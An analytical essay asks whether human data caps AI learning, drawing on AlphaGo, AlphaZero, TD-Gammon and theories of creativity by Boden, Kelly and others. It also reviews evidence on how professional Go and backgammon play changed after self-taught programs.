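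Agents would learn from long **streams of experience**. Most conversations with a language model are short, and little carries over from one to the next. A health assistant connected to someone's wearable devices could follow their sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice based on what worked. It could also learn to pursue a distant goal through steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even a short-term loss.

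Their **actions and observations** would go beyond conversation. Agents already run code and operate computers through the same screens people use, and Silver and Sutton imagine them also controlling telescopes or laboratory equipment. An agent that can act this way can try something no person would have suggested and see what happens.

**Grounded rewards** matter most to the argument about a ceiling. Developers often train language models on human prejudgement, in which a person rates an answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this usually creates an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. For example, human observers at first took Move 37 for a mistake. A program that had to please them would have learned to avoid it, but the result of the game did not depend on their opinion.

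A grounded reward measures consequences instead, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. People can still provide one. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward, but an expert who judges it from the recipe alone does not. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that selects signals relevant to a user's goal, such as heart rate and sleep for "improve my fitness", and changes if the user is unhappy with the results. A small amount of human data would then guide a large amount of independent learning. People would still choose the goal but have less say over how the agent reaches it.

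Finally, **planning and reasoning** would not have to follow human patterns. Language models learned to reason in words, partly by imitating how people think. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to find more efficient ones. They also want agents to build a world model that predicts the results of their actions, much as MuZero learned to predict the effects of its moves. They concede that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

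### A weak claim and a strong claim

The word "ceiling" can refer to two claims. The weak claim is that a learner can exceed its human sources. The strong claim is that human data holds a learner back, so the same learner would eventually do better without it.

The weak claim requires only that a learner that starts with human data and then learns from experience can outperform the best human source. The strong claim requires that an otherwise identical learner with no human data would outperform the one that started with it.

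The original AlphaGo already supports the weak claim, since it started by imitating amateurs and went on to beat Lee Sedol. This claim assumes that experience grows with the learner and that the reward does not depend on human opinion. Whether human data is running out does not affect the claim.

None of the three premises is enough to support the strong claim. A shortage of human data is a reason to find another source, but it does not make the existing data harmful. A limit on what imitation can teach would support the claim only if that limit persisted after the learner started to gather its own experience, because the learner can go on to learn in other ways.

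Silver's recent comparisons mostly support the weak claim. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (April 2026), he likened human data to a fossil fuel that had provided "an amazing shortcut", and learning from experience to a renewable fuel. This implies that human data is limited but still speeds up progress. He also imagined releasing a language model in a society that believed the Earth was flat. Unable to interact with the world, it would go on believing this even if it kept improving its own code. That seems right, but the example doesn't cover what would happen if the same model could then send out ships and study the results, which might well lead it to a different conclusion.

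Silver and Sutton's own examples from the history of science suggest that a system that starts with human data could move beyond it. They write that a system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Getting past each stage took experiments and observation. But the people who ran those experiments had usually grown up with the old ideas, so in effect they started with human data and corrected it.

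The strong claim could still plausibly be true, because a policy that has learned from people may rarely try the actions people avoid, and so never learn that they work. AlphaGo's search found move 37 anyway, but a learner that explores less might not find such a move. Sutton's history also implies that human knowledge helps early and hinders later. If human data has the same effect, a short experiment would favour the learner that started with it, and E would overtake H only after much more training.

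### Silver's and Sutton's companies

Both men have now founded companies to pursue this programme. Google DeepMind confirmed in January 2026 that Silver had left (Fortune, 2026), and his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build what he calls a superlearner. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which announces an investment by their firm, Sequoia Capital, Huang and Lin describe the superlearner as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience. It would have no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. If Silver accepted only the weak claim, he could start from human data and add experience, so leaving out human data altogether looks more like a bet on the strong claim.

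In April 2026 Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, which Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had given six new recruits the title of cofounder, including Oh, who will run its reinforcement learning work, but Constantin noted that month that it still had no product. The funding is a sign of investors' confidence in Silver, but it isn't evidence about whether human data is a ceiling.

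Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they say they want to build agents that never stop learning. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, but Sutton considers it "totally curable". The founders are aiming for a system with a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

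Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples, "a big mistake". Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's understanding of it can only be approximate and needs constant updating.

This is a problem for Silver's plan because his agents will, according to Constantin, learn in simulated worlds. Simulation is harmless for Go because the rules define the whole game, so a simulated game is a real one. But a simulated laboratory or economy leaves things out, and an agent trained in one cannot discover them. It may also learn strategies that work only because of the simulator's errors. If people design the simulator, their assumptions can limit the agent even when it has never seen a human example.

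## The view that self-play only explores a fixed space

Sceptics' best argument about AlphaGo Zero relies on the same complete rules that make simulation harmless for Go. If the rules already allow for every game that anyone could play, a program that plays itself can only find games within that set. Removing the human records changed how the program searched the set of possible games without changing the set itself.

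### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The rules of Go determine every legal game in advance.
2. The reward, which depends only on who wins, determines which moves are good.
3. Self-play changes the program's weights, but not the rules or the reward.
4. Transforming a space means making something possible that was not possible before.

It follows that self-play, however long it lasts, only explores.

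The second premise is stronger than it may look. Halina points out that someone could in principle solve Go by calculating an optimal value function, which gives the result of every position if both sides play perfectly. Call it v*. When a game is over, the score makes v* either 1 or −1. For any earlier position s,

v*(s) = max over a of −v*(s′),

where s′ is the position after move a. The minus sign is there because it is then the opponent's turn. Working backwards from finished games gives every position a value that owes nothing to anybody's opinion. Go is far too large for anyone to do this, so AlphaGo Zero had to learn an estimate instead.

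In a small game the calculation is easy. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing three counters loses, because the opponent can take whatever is left. The same is true of every multiple of three, and the player to move can win from any other number. A program could learn from self-play to leave its opponent a multiple of three. That strategy followed from the rules before anyone played, though it might impress someone new to the game. On the fixed-space view, move 37 is the same sort of discovery in a game too big to calculate.

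Defenders of this view can accept that the discovery was new. The firsthand accounts in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describe a move that broke the conventions of Go and an idea from outside human knowledge of the game, and both descriptions can fit something found by exploring a fixed space.

*Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies a theory by the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins to the mathematics behind reinforcement learning. Wiggins separates the set of acceptable ideas (the conceptual space) from the strategy for searching it and the standard for judging the results. In these terms, if the acceptable ideas are legal games and the standard is winning, self-play changes only the strategy.

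Wiggins also described transformation as exploration on a higher level, where the search is among possible sets of rules. This seems to undermine the distinction, since every transformation would then be exploration of a larger space. Boden replied that transformation alters some of the initial rules, even if the "metarules" that alter them stay the same, while exploration alters none. AlphaGo Zero has no metarule that could change how a player captures a stone, so by her definition it is exploring.

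### Hassabis's three levels

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of DeepMind, takes a similar view of his company's program. In a 2023 talk at MIT, he described three levels of AI creativity, which he called interpolation, extrapolation and invention. As Uzwyshyn summarises them, an interpolating system works strictly within existing data, an extrapolating system searches beyond familiar patterns but keeps to the rules of its field, and an inventing system creates a new paradigm. Move 37 is an example of extrapolation.

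Leaving out human records might help a system move from interpolation to extrapolation, since that step concerns data. There is no obvious reason why it should help the system move from extrapolation to invention, which concerns rules.

In *From games to biology and beyond*, published for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, Hassabis (2026) described move 37 as a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box. He wrote that true invention would require a system to go beyond new Go strategies and invent "a game as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go".

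Hassabis draws the same contrast in science. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he thinks coming up with a conjecture that mathematicians find meaningful is much harder than solving a hard problem, because asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He suggests training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He was sure that no system at the time of the interview could do it.

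The interview also suggests why DeepMind's methods might not be able to invent a game like Go. Hassabis looks for problems with an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise. Playing Go meets all three conditions, but inventing a game as good as Go lacks a clear objective, since nobody has a formula for depth or elegance.

He doesn't always define creativity the same way, though. In *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026), he describes it as forming a genuinely new concept that doesn't just extrapolate from what people already know. AlphaGo Zero learned nothing from human games, so it had no human knowledge of strategy to extrapolate from. It arguably meets this definition, and would fail only if creativity required changing the rules.

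### Who decides what counts as good

In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), the philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly argues that creativity in the fullest sense changes the standard by which people judge the work. He accepts that AlphaGo and its successors have a strong claim to have created a new way of playing, and that they are creative in some important sense. But "a Go strategy is good if and only if it wins", and no strategy can change that standard, which determines the system's reward. Kelly contrasts this with the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who gave up conventional tonality. A concert Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913 ended in a riot, but he eventually changed what people understood music to be.

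This supports the fixed-space argument, but Kelly gives a different reason for his further claim that no machine could do what Schoenberg did. He concedes that programmers could easily build a machine that rewrites its own rules of composition and produces music as strange as Schoenberg's was. He would still not count it as a creative artist, because he thinks people cannot regard an algorithm's output as expressing a vision of how the world should be. That objection would apply to any machine, regardless of whether it learned from human data or explored a fixed space.

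Boden's 2009 article came seven years before the match in Seoul, but it mentions Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov. She credited it with new combinations of moves, one of which seemed so unlike a computer's that Kasparov accused its programmers of cheating. So she was willing to call a game program's moves creative, but she classed them as combination, not transformation. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, given after AlphaGo, Boden (2018) argued that computers have no needs and therefore no real goals. If she is right, winning was never AlphaGo's own aim, and the standard of success came entirely from people.

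### Budd and Scarfe: exploratory but authentic

Exploring a fixed space can still be a serious achievement. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026), Jeremy Budd, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, and Tim Scarfe, from the interview series Machine Learning Street Talk, describe AlphaGo and AlphaZero as exploratory in Boden's sense. They still rate both systems as more creative than language models.

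They think that a creative idea has to originate in the system that produces it, and that this requires understanding how the idea developed. Their main example is Picbreeder, a website where users evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing which variant to develop next. One series of choices led to a picture of a skull, although no user had been aiming for one. The neural network that generated it was neatly organised, so that changing one number could open the mouth and changing another could make an eye wink. When researchers trained the same kind of network directly to reproduce such a picture, the result looked almost identical, but the network was internally disorganised.

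On this basis, Budd and Scarfe regard language models as mostly derivative. These models compress vast amounts of text and fill in the gaps between examples, with little grasp of how the ideas in the text came about. AlphaZero has no human games to recombine. It works out unfamiliar positions by searching, and it developed each of its habits over millions of games against itself. Budd and Scarfe therefore call move 37 "an authentic creative discovery", although the original AlphaGo, which played it, had started by learning from human games.

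Their low opinion of language models also applies mainly to models working alone. They think better of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to computer programs and an automatic test selects the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, down from a record of 49 set in 1969. People had chosen the problem and the measure of success here too.

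Budd and Scarfe base their case against transformation on what happens when the rules change. They say AlphaZero would fail at "chess with one rule change" unless it trained again from scratch, whereas the former world champion Magnus Carlsen could adapt at once. For example, if the counter game changes so that whoever takes the last counter loses, the losing numbers become one, four, seven and so on. A program that has only learned to leave multiples of three will leave its opponent in a winning position every time, but someone who understands why the old strategy worked can find the new one in a minute.

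Halina gives the example of bangneki, a Korean variant of Go in which the loser pays a fixed wager for every ten points of the losing margin. AlphaGo received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, so it was not trained to maximize its margin.

This is good evidence that such programs have a narrow understanding of their game, but it is weaker evidence about transformation, because Carlsen would be adapting to a rule that somebody else had changed rather than changing it himself. Budd and Scarfe also admit that the line between exploring and transforming depends partly on who is judging. They would rather ask how deep a system's understanding goes.

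### Does the argument prove too much?

A person who works out the trick with the counters has found the same thing the program found. Taken strictly, the argument applies equally to self-play and human play, and to programs that started with human games and those that didn't.

Mathematics raises the same difficulty. The axioms and rules of inference that mathematicians choose determine which theorems follow. In *Three Types of Creativity*, a chapter of *The Creativity Code*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy describes the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Mathematicians spent 150 years working out the complete list from a definition with four axioms. One entry, the Monster, has more symmetries than the Earth has atoms. Du Sautoy calls the classification "a tour de force of exploratory creativity".

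Defenders of this view can therefore accept that Go masters and most mathematicians also explore. Du Sautoy reports Boden's estimate that exploration accounts for 97% of human creativity, and Boden wrote that even Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it. But if most human creativity is exploration, saying that self-play "only explores" is a much weaker criticism.

The view is harder to accept for mathematics and physics. Kelly says that Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck reshaped mathematics with new forms of reasoning, whereas a machine that settles a famous open problem is more like AlphaGo. Yet Noether's theorems follow from axioms, just as anyone else's do. Gravity also behaved the same way long before Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and whether a theory of it fits the observations doesn't depend on anyone's taste. If a fixed domain with a fixed test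 of success rules out transformation, then Einstein was exploring too, and Hassabis's 1910 experiment would not be a test of invention.

If the conceptual space is a way of thinking, Einstein transformed it by changing the concepts physicists used, even though he left nature as it was. But by that definition a Go program might transform it too, as Halina believes AlphaGo did. Kelly could give a better answer based on his point that others wrote down the equations of special relativity before Einstein, who gets the credit because he understood what they meant and could convince other physicists. AlphaGo Zero can't explain its moves in that way. This difference may well be important, but it concerns the discoverer's understanding and would remain even if the space were not fixed.

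The problem is that the argument uses "possible" in two senses. In the first premise, a possible game is one that the rules permit. When Boden describes transformation, she often means ideas that a person could not previously have had. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats the difference between exploration and transformation as one of degree for a similar reason. In practice, a search may never reach a region, whether a hard constraint or a bias in the search keeps it out. Self-play can't change which moves are legal, but it can make neglected legal moves reachable.

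### Leaving the game

People can also change the rules of the game, and have invented variants such as Tibetan Go and bangneki. AlphaGo Zero can only place a stone or pass, so it cannot propose a new rule.

Mathematicians can use this freedom and still be doing mathematics. Du Sautoy's example of a transformation is the square root of minus one, which mathematicians introduced in the sixteenth century although many believed no such number existed. Adding it contradicted nothing in earlier mathematics. He wonders whether a computer would have come up with it if all its data indicated that no number has a negative square. Go players can't make a similar change, because anyone who changes the rules during a game is no longer playing Go.

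But this reply appeals to what else people can do, which doesn't change what they discover at the board. If Lee Sedol had played move 37, his ability to invent a new game would not have made the move any more of a transformation. If the move was exploration whoever played it, the argument shows little about learning without human data in particular. If it would have been more than exploration had Lee played it, defenders of the view need to explain how a player's other abilities change the kind of discovery a move is.

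They also need to show that the limit comes from self-play and not from the narrow job DeepMind gave the program, since nobody asked AlphaGo Zero to design games. Attempts to have machines invent games are a more direct test, but someone must decide what makes one game better than another, and Kelly's objection about the standard of success could apply to that decision too.

It also isn't obvious that a system must change the game to transform a domain. *Universe of Thoughts* accepts a change of rules as a useful transformation only if the change preserves the original task and its core difficulty, which would exclude inventing a new game. Defenders of the fixed-space view therefore have to explain why the space that matters is the set of legal games rather than players' ideas about them.

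## The view that self-play transformed how people understand Go

Halina follows Boden in defining a conceptual space in terms of a social group, so the space that matters to her is Go players' ideas about the game. She reports that before 2016, professionals broadly agreed that human play was approaching perfection. AlphaGo then won with moves that contradicted what they taught. In her view, this radically transformed the space, a kind of creativity that people had traditionally thought AI could not achieve.

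The argument depends on two claims: that the Go community's thinking changed deeply, and that AlphaGo deserves the credit.

### Insight without general understanding

Halina reaches this conclusion by comparing AlphaGo with animals that seem to solve problems by insight. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees examine an out-of-reach banana and then apparently grasp the whole solution at once. In a later experiment with ravens, food hung from a perch on a long string. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then suddenly pulled up a length, stood on the slack and pulled again until it had the food.

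Psychologists often explain such feats by saying that the animal can simulate a series of actions before trying them, and that it understands general properties of objects, such as rigidity, which it can apply to an unfamiliar problem.

Halina thinks AlphaGo has something like the first ability, because its tree search tries out moves without committing to them. But she thinks it lacks the second, because it has learned only about the standard game on a 19 by 19 board. She extends this point to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. So she denies that AlphaGo has animal-like insight but credits it with transformational creativity, and infers that a system can transform a domain without understanding anything outside it.

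Budd and Scarfe cite the same limits in arguing, partly on that basis, that AlphaGo was merely exploratory. But they mean the space that the rules define, so they and Halina could both be right about what AlphaGo can do.

### How expertise can narrow a search

Halina also suggests that experts had neglected some of the moves AlphaGo found because of what psychologists call functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a 1945 experiment, people received a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and had to attach the lit candle to a wall. Few thought of emptying the box and tacking it to the wall as a shelf.

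Joseki and proverbs may have a similar effect in Go. They make the game easier to learn and remember, but a player who has avoided a type of move for years, among colleagues who also avoid it, has little reason to look at it again. Kim Sung Yong, a professional of the highest rank, compared human players to artists who start a landscape and keep drawing it whatever happens, and said AlphaGo can switch to a portrait. Halina attributes the program's freedom from such habits to exploration and tens of millions of games against itself.

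Chess players may have the same problem. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point to three "golden rules" of the opening: control the centre, develop the pieces and bring the king to safety. They suggest these rules incline players towards certain moves, whereas AlphaZero learned for itself when each consideration matters.

Human chess concepts can limit players, but many probably also capture something real about the game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers could accurately predict many of these concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, which suggests that the program had developed something close to them without ever seeing a human game. Players may go wrong mainly by applying good concepts too rigidly.

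### Did professional play change?

In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost all three games of a match against AlphaGo Master. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) reports that he declared that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". His remark is good evidence of how shaken professionals were, but game records are better evidence of whether they played differently.

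Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the program KataGo chose its own best alternative and estimated the chance of winning after each. The researchers scored the human move as

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

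If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the human's gave 49%, the human's move scored 97%. The average score changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. This move should come later as records accumulate, because more sequences have already been played. It did until the programs arrived, when players began to leave known sequences earlier.

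New moves also became better. The table shows average move quality, in percentage points, relative to familiar moves before the programs arrived, adjusted for differences between players and between stages of the game. It combines effects that Shin and colleagues estimated separately.

| | Before the programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Leaving known play used to cost a professional about 0.61 points on average. Afterwards, it cost only about 0.09.

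The researchers tested whether players had improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the quality of the rest still rose. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence. To test whether the new ideas were just copies, they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records. Human players still seemed to depart from known play sooner than before.

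Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole rise. But the quality score relies on KataGo's judgement, so a player who picked up KataGo's mistakes would appear to improve. This probably accounts for little of the rise, because KataGo is so much stronger than any professional.

Timing alone also can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty led to better decisions. *Computers and chess masters* (2024) describes a natural experiment that gives stronger evidence of the programs' role. It compared Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, with players who did. Only the players with access improved significantly.

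### How radical was the change?

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, offers the main evidence against the word "radically". He tracked how often players chose each combination of the first two moves in 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. The main families of openings remained the ones players had established during the twentieth century. Beheim also mapped games by their first 50 moves and found no new clusters after AlphaGo. Young Japanese professionals had caused a much greater upheaval in the 1930s.

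The spike could be brief even if the change in play was lasting, because Beheim's measure compares each period with the one before. It falls once players settle into new habits, even if they never return to the old ones. The absence of new families is stronger evidence against a transformation. But players can keep an opening and still change their minds about how to continue it, and Beheim acknowledges that programs have modified many well-known sequences. Halina's claim is about players' understanding, which is hard to infer from their first two moves. Professionals seem to have revised many judgements while keeping most of their existing framework.

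### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used chess to test more directly whether people can absorb a self-taught program's ideas. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the 2023 work, they looked for concepts inside AlphaZero that were absent from human games.

AlphaZero's network converts each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse line, z⁻. They then looked for the simplest list of weights, v, for which

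v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step t. The weights pick out something that the preferred line has more of, which could be the reason for the plan. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers then tested the candidates in two more ways. They first checked whether they could teach each concept to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, and rejected another 27.1% of those remaining.

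Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without a description of the concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, although one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

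In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so in one continuation White could give up the queen a few moves later and still have the better position. The grandmaster later called the idea "clever".

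The experiment was small and had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues accept that the grandmasters may partly have learned to expect strange moves in general, though they think players of this strength already look for them. Results got worse on 2 of the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues also noted in 2023 that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another. They suspected that familiar strategies still influenced the grandmasters' choices, which sounds much like functional fixedness.

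### Who did the transforming?

AlphaGo played moves and estimated its chances of winning, but it didn't output reasons for its moves. Professionals had to work out why the moves were good and decide which old teachings to drop. On one view, then, people transformed Go, and AlphaGo only provided something for them to explain, much as a fossil can overturn a theory of evolution without being creative.

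The evidence against memorisation strengthens this objection. If professionals improved even on moves where they disagreed with KataGo, they had probably developed ideas of their own. Budd and Scarfe also quote a team led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind, which calls a system open-ended if its products remain new to an observer who can still learn from them. AlphaGo qualifies by that definition partly because people who study its play improve, though they still lose to its later strategies.

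Unlike a fossil, AlphaGo's move was an answer to a problem. AlphaGo compared many possible continuations and selected the move for its chance of winning, so the solution existed before anyone could explain it. Similarly, the plan to sacrifice the queen was AlphaZero's, even though researchers had to find it and a grandmaster had to explain what was good about it.

Human innovators also depend on other people to take up their ideas. Beheim describes how Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an increasingly popular eighth move in 1996. The move disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards. Other players chose to drop it, but Go Seigen still deserves much of the credit. Unlike AlphaGo, he could presumably defend his opinion in conversation, so the parallel isn't exact.

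It is most plausible to credit AlphaGo with producing the moves and people with turning them into a new way of thinking. This supports Halina's claim if responsibility for a transformation can be shared, but it falls short of Boden's deepest cases.

### AlphaGo started with human games

Halina's main example and move 37 both come from AlphaGo, which started with human data. If AlphaGo transformed Go, the transformation did not require removing that data.

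One reply, made by Halina and in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), is that the unconventional moves came from self-play. That may well be right, but it defends self-play, which a program can use whether or not it started with human games.

Another reply is that professionals learned more from the programs they could use at home, some of which had taught themselves from scratch, than from AlphaGo's few public games. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year. DeepMind did not publish AlphaGo Zero's method until October 2017, so the program that began the improvement can't have been based on it. Self-taught programs may have contributed to the later gains, which reached about two percentage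 points in under two years. None of these studies compares people who trained with self-taught programs to people who trained with programs that had started from human games.

A better reply is that self-taught programs give players an independent check on their beliefs. When the original AlphaGo chose a traditional opening, it might have been repeating what it had learned from people. A program that has never seen a human game cannot have picked up its preferences that way. Beheim treats such programs as a natural experiment, and takes their agreement with many modern human openings as a sign that centuries of collective effort had worked rather well. On this account, learning without human data helped players tell which of their old beliefs were worth keeping, though it was not needed to start the change.

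## Which human beliefs about games self-play overturned

Go, chess and backgammon players have all given up beliefs about their games after studying programs that learned through self-play. A distinction that philosophers drew decades earlier helps show whether any of those beliefs was part of the game itself or only a view about how to play it well.

### Rules that create a game and rules for winning it

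The American philosopher John Searle separates rules by whether the activity they govern could exist without them. People could drive before anyone told them to keep to the right, so that rule is regulative. The rules of chess are constitutive, because chess could not exist without them, and anyone who ignores enough of them is not playing it. Searle (2018), in *Constitutive Rules*, gives such rules the typical form "x counts as y in context c". For example, moving one square counts as a legal move for a king but not for a knight.

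In *The Grasshopper*, a philosophical book about games, Bernard Suits puts advice on how to win in its own category, rules of skill, separate from a game's constitutive rules. Kobiela (2018) examines the book in *The Ludic Background of Constitutive Rules in Bernard Suits*. Suits observed that games forbid the easiest way of getting what the players are after. A marathon runner, for example, wants to cross the line first but may not take the underground. Constitutive rules impose such restrictions, and rules of skill recommend the best remaining means. Breaking a rule of skill usually means playing badly, but according to Suits, a player who breaks a constitutive rule is, to that extent, no longer playing the game.

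In a story by Suits, which appears in Broadview Press' *The Rules of the Game*, Ivan and Abdul play six normal moves of chess before Ivan gives check with an illegal queen move. Abdul puts the queen in his pocket. Ivan rearranges the pieces into checkmate and announces that he has won, and Abdul throws nearly everything else on the floor. The two men stopped playing chess when Ivan made the illegal move, so neither has discovered a new strategy.

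This standard is too strict for some sports. A footballer who grabs an opponent's shirt to stop an attack breaks a rule on purpose and gives away a free kick, but is still playing football. Kaluziński (2018), in *What Does it Mean that Constitutive Rules Are in Force?*, therefore separates a small hard core of rules that players must intend to follow from rules they can break if they accept the penalty. Board games leave much less room for deliberate fouls, and AlphaGo Zero's training games left none because the program could choose only legal moves.

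The rules of a game rest on what Kaluziński calls a deep convention, a shared understanding of what a competitive game is. A basketball team that commits no fouls but never tries to score follows the rulebook but violates this convention. A game then has three layers: deep conventions, constitutive rules, and rules of efficiency, which Suits called rules of skill. In a self-taught program, the reward serves as the deep convention by making winning the aim.

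A strategic convention, such as a Go proverb, is a rule of skill that a community shares. A belief is a rule of skill if a player can do the opposite of what it recommends without stopping the game or voiding the result.

### Backgammon: a habit that came and went

The earliest clear case comes from backgammon, more than 20 years before AlphaGo. Two players each move 15 checkers around a track of 24 points by rolling two dice, and the first to take all their checkers off the board wins. Landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent.

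TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM, learned backgammon by playing against itself. The first version was purely self-taught and received only the number of checkers on each point. Within a few thousand games it was hitting lone checkers, keeping its own safe and building new blocking points, as human players do. After 200,000 games it had reached a strong intermediate level. The versions that challenged the world's best players also received hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade, but no expert games, according to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995).

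TD-Gammon upset the way experts habitually played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, explains that 3-1 and 6-1 make a good point immediately, so only the other three leave a real choice about how to use the 1. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had "slotted", moving a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. The opponent hits that checker with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, but if they miss, the player can usually add a second checker and own a valuable point.

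TD-Gammon instead favoured "splitting", which uses the 1 to separate the two checkers furthest from home. In 1992 Robertie, a former world champion, published the program's analysis of slotting and splitting. The analysis was based on rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. A few leading players tried splitting and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from top competition.

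Slotting was clearly a rule of skill, since the rules of the game allow both slotting and splitting. The habit was also newer than the word "overturned" suggests. The Gammon Press describes the 1970s and 1980s as the heyday of slotting, when players thought the older, more patient style was antiquated. It credits two other programs of the 1990s, Jellyfish and Snowie, with the move away from slotting, so TD-Gammon probably deserves only part of the credit.

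The change was also partly reversed later. According to The Gammon Press, the later program Extreme Gammon rates slotting as the better play with a 2-1, and rollouts support it. Human players had probably been right about that one of the three rolls before self-play changed their minds. Woolsey (1995), one of the game's leading analysts, had warned players not to trust the programs' verdicts completely, because a program's own weaknesses can distort its rollouts. When an opponent hits a slotted checker, the player often ends up in a backgame, a difficult defence with several checkers stuck far behind. A program that plays backgames badly will lose too many of them and therefore underrate slotting.

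### Go: joseki as a stage in learning

AlphaGo Zero's training shows in more detail how a self-taught player picks up conventions and drops them. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* tracks which corner sequence the program played most often as training went on. After 10 hours, it was a weak one. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, which human professionals also play. In this sequence, a player places a stone three lines from each edge to invade a corner that the opponent has staked out. AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation and preferred it.

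The program discovered human joseki through self-play, relied on them for a while, and then switched to other sequences that won more often. It also learned on its own most of the ideas that a Go textbook covers, including territory, influence, the initiative, endgame technique and how to keep a group of stones alive.

AlphaGo Zero learned some parts of Go in a different order from people. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but the program learned them only much later in training. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps extending them, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. A person who has seen the pattern can follow it in their head across the board. The program may have taken longer because it had to learn from the results of its games that a stone in one corner can decide a fight in another.

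The conventions that professionals revised concern timing and price more than the basic ideas. Halina describes three examples from AlphaGo's play:

- **Leaving a joseki early.** AlphaGo regularly stopped one or more moves before the accepted end of a joseki and played elsewhere. In effect, it valued a first move in another part of the board more highly than the last moves of the sequence.
- **Invading at 3-3.** The invader takes the corner but lets the opponent build a wall facing the centre. Professionals knew the invasion well. What surprised them was that the program played it early, when the rest of the board was nearly empty and such a wall ought to have been most useful.
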